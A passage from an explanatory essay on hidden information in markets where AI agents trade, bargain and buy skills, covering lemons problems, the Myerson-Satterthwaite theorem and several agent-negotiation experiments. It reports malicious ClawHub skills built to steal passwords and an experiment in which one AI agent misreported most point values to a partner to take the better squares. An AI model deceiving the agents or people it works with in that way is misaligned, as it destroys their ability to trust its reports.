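In a lemons market, good suppliers leave as bad ones take over. *ASTELD* (2026) reports two scans of ClawHub. Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, and a later scan by Bitdefender found at least 824 among more than 10,700. Between the scans, the number of unflagged skills grew from about 2,500 to about 9,900, while the share flagged as malicious fell from 12 to 8 per cent. The two companies may have used different criteria, and a harmless skill isn't necessarily a good one. Even so, the figures suggest that bad suppliers arrived along with many others, and they give no sign that good ones left.

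The attackers wanted passwords, so unlike someone selling a lemon, they would have come whatever users paid for skills. They could still harm honest authors if users stopped installing skills from strangers, much as Akerlof feared that swindlers would drive away honest business. Neither scan measured whether this happened.

Mittal's argument is about careless work rather than theft. The best evidence on that comes from an audit by the security company Snyk, cited in *SoK* (2026), which found at least one security flaw in 36.8 per cent of published skills, far more than the share that were malicious. Authors may have been careless because they gained nothing from taking care, or they may have been inexperienced. A single audit can't show whether quality is falling. Researchers could find out by tracking over time whether careful authors attract more users than careless ones and whether they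 keep their skills up to date.

Marketplaces have begun to give users more information. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) notes that ClawHub shows each skill's version history, downloads, stars and a summary of security scans. Bouzoukas (2026), in *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, argues that marketplaces should also verify publishers, explain what each add-on can access, keep records of what it did and be able to switch it off quickly. Verifying publishers would make it harder for an attacker to return under a new name. But a user who sees a verified publisher and a clean scan still doesn't know how often the skill gives the right answer.

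## Bargaining: when each side has private facts

When two parties haggle over a price, both have private facts, whereas in the markets described so far usually only one side did. The seller knows the least it would accept, the buyer knows the most it would pay, and each can get a better price if the other misjudges that limit. As a result, a deal that would benefit both can fall through even when both know exactly what is for sale.

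### A desk that stays unsold

A second-hand desk has one owner and one interested buyer, and both can see its condition. The lowest price the owner would accept and the highest price the buyer would pay are each equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $100, and each person knows only their own. Half the time the buyer values the desk more than the owner does, and in those cases it ought to change hands.

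The buyer and the owner agree to each write down a price, and to trade at the midpoint if the buyer's is at least as high as the owner's. If both wrote honest prices, every worthwhile trade would happen, but the owner can get a better price by asking for more, and the buyer by offering less. In the standard equilibrium, the owner asks for $25 plus two thirds of the least they would accept, and the buyer offers $8.33 plus two thirds of the most they would pay. An owner who would accept $36 therefore asks for $49. A buyer who would pay $70 offers $55, and they trade at $52. But a buyer who would pay $55 offers only $45, so they miss a trade that would have gained them $19 in total.

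With these strategies, the desk changes hands only if the buyer's value exceeds the owner's by at least $25, a quarter of the range. That rules out 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades, but these trades would have produced the smallest gains, so the two sides still realise about 84 per cent of the possible gains. No other way of bargaining would do better on average.

### Why no procedure saves every deal

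Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that the problem extends beyond the desk example. When neither side knows the other's valuation and the two are independent, no procedure that both sides join voluntarily, and in which they can misstate their valuations, can bring about every worthwhile trade unless an outsider puts in money. This applies to haggling, auctions and arbitration.

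Under one procedure that rewards honesty, the buyer pays the figure the owner names, and the owner receives the figure the buyer names. Neither can improve their own price by lying, so both may as well be honest. But if the owner names $36 and the buyer names $55, the buyer pays $36, the owner receives $55, and someone else has to supply the missing $19. Each side collects an information rent of $19 from a trade that creates only $19 of value. No procedure that secures every worthwhile deal can make these rents small enough for the trades to cover them.

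The theorem applies only if the gains from trade are uncertain, and *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) includes this condition when restating it. If everyone knew that the owner would accept $40 and the buyer would pay $60, they could trade at $50 every time. A fixed price does fairly well even when the gains are uncertain. If the owner and buyer of the desk could only accept or refuse $50, they would have no reason to bluff and would realise three quarters of the possible gains, not much less than under the best form of bargaining.

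The owner's secret doesn't affect what the desk is worth to the buyer, so this isn't a lemons problem. In Akerlof's market, a seller's willingness to accept a low price gives the buyer a reason to worry about the car, whereas the desk's buyer would be pleased. The textbook section *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* points out that public information can ease a lemons problem, but that bargaining can fail even when buyers know the quality, if there are only a few buyers and sellers. An inspection wouldn't help the desk's owner and buyer agree, but a second buyer would make it riskier for the first to offer too little.

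### What the supplier knew

Huang and colleagues tested whether AI agents lose deals in this way. They had two AI agents, a supplier and a purchaser, bargain over a price for up to ten rounds. The supplier knew its cost and the purchaser knew the most it could pay. These were $40 and $120 in half of the set-ups, and $70 and $150 in the other half. A deal was therefore always worth $80 in total, which was lost if the agents failed to agree.

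The researchers also varied what the supplier knew about the purchaser. The supplier got either no extra information, a hint that the purchaser was in a hurry, confirmation that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier, or all of that plus the purchaser's exact limit. They measured exploitation as the share of the $80 that went to the supplier.

The supplier's share was highest when it knew the limit. It then took up to 56 per cent in the set-ups with lower prices, at a price of about $85, and up to 68 per cent in those with higher prices, at about $124. Even so, the supplier was far from taking everything, and 56 per cent is only slightly more than an even split.

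Deals collapsed in one set-up, where the costs were higher and the supplier knew that the purchaser was desperate but not how much it could pay. In theory, a supplier in that position has reason to hold out for a high price and may ask for more than the purchaser has, which it could avoid if it knew the limit. But no collapse was reported in the set-up with lower prices, where the supplier knew the same things and just as much was at stake. Each of the eight set-ups had only three runs, so the collapse may be due to chance. A mere hint of urgency slightly lowered the supplier's share in one half of the experiment and raised it in the other.

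A high price and a failed deal are also different kinds of harm. Charging $124 instead of $110 moves $14 from the purchaser to the supplier, but if they fail to agree, they lose the $80 that the deal would have gained them in total.

Sellers can learn about buyers from data as well as from hints. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites a field experiment by Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra in which a firm used machine learning to set a separate price for each customer. They estimated that this raised expected profit by 19 per cent over the best single price and cut customers' total gain by 23 per cent. More than 60 per cent of customers still got a lower price, because a seller that knows who can't pay much has a reason to charge them less.

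### A better negotiator

Agents can also differ in how well they bargain. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which 69 of the company's employees let AI agents sell their belongings and buy other people's. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents interviewed them about what they wanted, then negotiated for them without checking back. The employees honored the deals from one run, handing over the goods for 186 sales worth just over $4,000 in total.

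Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time and didn't tell participants until the end which one counted or how they differed. In two versions, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its leading one. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12.

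One employee had their agent write like a down-on-his-luck cowboy. The agent announced in its advert that it had up to $100 to spend on a bike, and it paid an Opus seller $65 for a folding bike that needed repair. In another run, the same buyer bought the same bike from a Haiku seller for $38.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices to begin with.

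People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in three.

This makes the quality of the negotiator itself a hidden fact. A customer who can't tell a good negotiator from a poor one has little reason to pay more for the good one, and a company that sells negotiating agents could save money by quietly using a cheaper model, as some resellers of language models appear to do. But the participants were volunteers trading cheap goods with colleagues, and they might have been more attentive if they had been selling a house. Much stronger models are now available, so the gap between a good agent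 and a cheap one may also have changed.

### Dealers that learn only from profit

Language models are trained on text about haggling and markets for lemons, so their failures in bargaining might be imitations of that text. Imitation can't explain the failures of programs that learn only from reward, because they aren't trained on any text.

Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo studied such programs as market makers, the dealers who quote prices at which they will buy or sell a security. A market maker faces adverse selection because some of its customers know more than it does. Suppose a share will turn out to be worth $90 or $110, with equal probability. Three customers in ten know which, and they buy only if it is $110 and sell only if it is $90. The others buy or sell at random. When a customer wants to buy, there is then a 65% chance that the share is worth $110 and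 a 35% chance that it is worth $90, for an average of $103. The dealer must therefore charge at least $103 to break even and, similarly, can pay no more than $97 when it buys. At those break-even prices, uninformed customers lose an average of $3 per trade, and some may stop trading.

The programs started with no knowledge of any of this. They tried out prices and came to favour the ones that had earned the most. In doing so, they learned to allow for better-informed customers, much as the theory predicts. An AI trader can therefore learn to account for hidden information from its losses alone, without being taught the theory.

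The programs didn't learn to compete fully, however. Their prices stayed above the break-even level for a dealer, though by less when more programs competed. Luck may partly explain the high prices. A program that tries a low price and happens to meet several informed customers gets poor results, and may not try that price again often enough to learn that it is profitable.

### When silence gives the game away

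If private facts make deals fail, the parties could try proving them to each other. A supplier with high costs would like to do this, because a purchaser who knows the costs can't expect a low price. Suppose costs of $10, $20, $30 and $40 are equally likely, and an accountant will certify the figure for free. The supplier with costs of $40 gets a certificate. Purchasers then assume that suppliers without one have costs of $20 on average, so the supplier with costs of $30 gets a certificate too. The supplier with costs of $20 follows for the same reason, and only the one with costs of $10 has nothing to gain from a certificate. Purchasers can then infer that a supplier without a certificate has costs of $10, so they know every supplier's costs.

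Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument about product quality in 1981. Buyers treat silence as bad news, as they did with the unappraised paintings, so sellers can be expected to reveal what they know voluntarily wherever proof is free.

In practice, proof usually costs something. If an item may be worth anything from $0 to $100 to a buyer and a certificate costs $10, sellers of items worth less than $20 won't buy one. Their items are worth $10 on average, so buyers pay $10 for an uncertified item, and a seller whose item is worth $20 ends up with $10 with or without a certificate.

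Buyers also stop assuming the worst about a seller who shows no proof if some sellers have none to show. Suppose certificates are free but half of the sellers can't get one. Buyers can't tell these sellers from the ones who are hiding a bad result, so they would pay about $41 for an uncertified item. Any seller whose certificate shows a lower value than that does better by not showing it.

*Paying to Know* (2026) proposes a market in which this difference would matter a great deal. A public listing for a car, for example, would show only facts that are cheap to publish, such as its model, mileage and asking price. The buyer's AI agent would then make tiny payments to unlock verified records that the seller or a reviewer had chosen to offer. The paper mentions that sellers might hold back unfavourable evidence but doesn't address the problem. The agent should assume the worst if it can see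 that an inspection report exists and isn't for sale. But if it can't tell whether anyone ever inspected the car, a seller can withhold a bad report and look like an owner who never had an inspection.

Some facts are hard to prove. A supplier can show its invoices, but no document proves that a purchaser wouldn't pay another $10. If nobody can check a report, the party making it may lie. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, one agent could see how many points each square on a map was worth, and it reported the values to a second agent, which chose a square first. The first agent then chose from the remaining squares. It misreported 72 of 128 values, mostly by swapping ones and twos. In every round of the paper's example run, the second agent took a square worth 1 because the first had called it a 2, and the first took the square that was actually worth 2.

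The agents had instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own second. In the example run, the lies didn't lower the team's score, because the two agents still took the best two squares each time. The first agent was following its instructions, which didn't require honesty.

### Reading and forgetting

Information is hard to sell because a buyer can't judge a report without reading it, and after reading it has no need to pay. Suppose a market report costs $20 and has a 30 per cent chance of being worth $50 to a customer, but is otherwise useless. Before the customer reads it, the report is worth $15 on average, so the customer doesn't buy it.

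*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, a paper from 2024, proposed a way round this called the Information Bazaar. The customer sends an AI agent, which reads the report, decides whether it is worth the price and, if not, forgets it. Unlike a person, the agent can be made to forget, because its operator can delete everything it has read. The customer would then buy the report in the 30 per cent of cases where it is useful and gain $30 each time. In the paper's simulated market, agents that could inspect information before buying it produced better answers.

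The same method could help two parties bargain. For instance, a supplier could let the buyer's agent examine its accounts on the condition that the agent reports only whether the price is reasonable.

The seller would need to be sure that the agent really forgets. If the agent runs on the buyer's own computer, the buyer could keep a copy of everything it reads, so the agent would have to run on sealed hardware or be run by a neutral operator. The agent's decision can also reveal part of the secret. If it reads a report on whether a company is about to fail and declines to buy the report, the buyer may guess that it contained nothing alarming. Inspection also helps a buyer judge relevance better than accuracy, because a well-written false report may look just as useful as a true one.

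### Programs that reveal only to each other

A buyer who admits that they would pay $55 for the desk risks having to pay $55. They would be more willing to admit it if the owner first promised not to take advantage of it, but people can break such promises. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton showed in 2023 how computer programs that can read each other's code might avoid this problem. Each program can be written to reveal its private information only if the other is built to do the same and to use what it learns in an agreed way.

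For the desk, the owner and buyer might agree to split the difference. The owner's program proves that the owner would accept $36, the buyer's program proves that the buyer would pay $55, and they trade at $45.50. The same sale failed when each side wrote down a price. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that, under certain conditions, such commitments can make bargaining fully efficient without a mediator. Their result is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which concerns parties that can misstate their figures.

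Some buyers would be reluctant to join, because a buyer who would pay more than about $85 for the desk does slightly better on average by shading their offer than by splitting the difference honestly. But if only those buyers refused, the owner could infer from a refusal that the buyer would pay a lot, so the reasoning about silence applies here too.

The harder problem is proving that a disclosed limit is true. A program's code can show that its owner entered a limit of $55, but not that the owner would walk away at $56. An owner who expects the programs to split the difference has a reason to enter $45 instead. Programs that can read each other's code can't detect this, because the owner lied before either program started. Conditional disclosure therefore works best for facts that someone can check independently, such as a supplier's invoices or the result of an inspection.

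### Proving the wrong thing

In Xie's July 2026 model, two parties can easily verify the wrong fact. A seller's agent estimates a product's value to the buyer and sets a price that leaves the buyer a promised share of that value. The buyer's agent makes its own estimate and accepts only a price that leaves the buyer a minimum share. The table gives three examples of how such a deal can fail.

| Seller's estimate and promised share | Buyer's estimate and minimum share | Price | Buyer's limit | What proof would help |
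|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100, 20% | $90, 20% | $80 | $72 | Evidence behind the seller's estimate |
| $100, 20% | $100, 20%, but the buyer doubts that the seller follows its rule | $80 | $80 | Evidence that the seller followed its rule |
| $100, 10% | $100, 20% | $90 | $80 | None |

In the top row, both sides have the same idea of a fair split but can't agree because they apply it to different estimates of the product's value. Proof that the seller had followed its rule wouldn't persuade the buyer to pay $80, but evidence that the product is worth $100 might. In the middle row, both sides already agree on the value, so that evidence would be useless. In the bottom row, they disagree about how to share the gain, and no evidence about the product or the seller's conduct can settle that.

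More evidence can leave the buyer worse off. Evidence of a high value can save a sale, but it can also let the seller charge more for a sale that would have happened anyway. Xie finds that sellers may provide too little evidence because they don't benefit when it spares buyers from checking for themselves. They may also provide too much when its main effect is to let them charge more.

The right kind of proof can also change the rules that people give their agents. In one of Xie's examples, a product is worth either 1 or 3 to the buyer. If the seller can't prove that it holds back on price, it charges as much as it can, and the buyer tells its agent to insist on 25 per cent of the estimated value. Once the seller can prove that it holds back, it does so, and the buyer settles for 5 per cent. The seller's payoff rises by 29 per cent before subtracting the cost of the proof.

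This example depends on a finely chosen value for the buyer's loss from being strict, which arises partly because a strict agent turns down some good offers. With Xie's other figures unchanged, the whole shift happens only if that loss is between about 0.220 and 0.228. Below that range, the buyer would stay strict even with proof, and above it, the buyer would have been lenient from the start.
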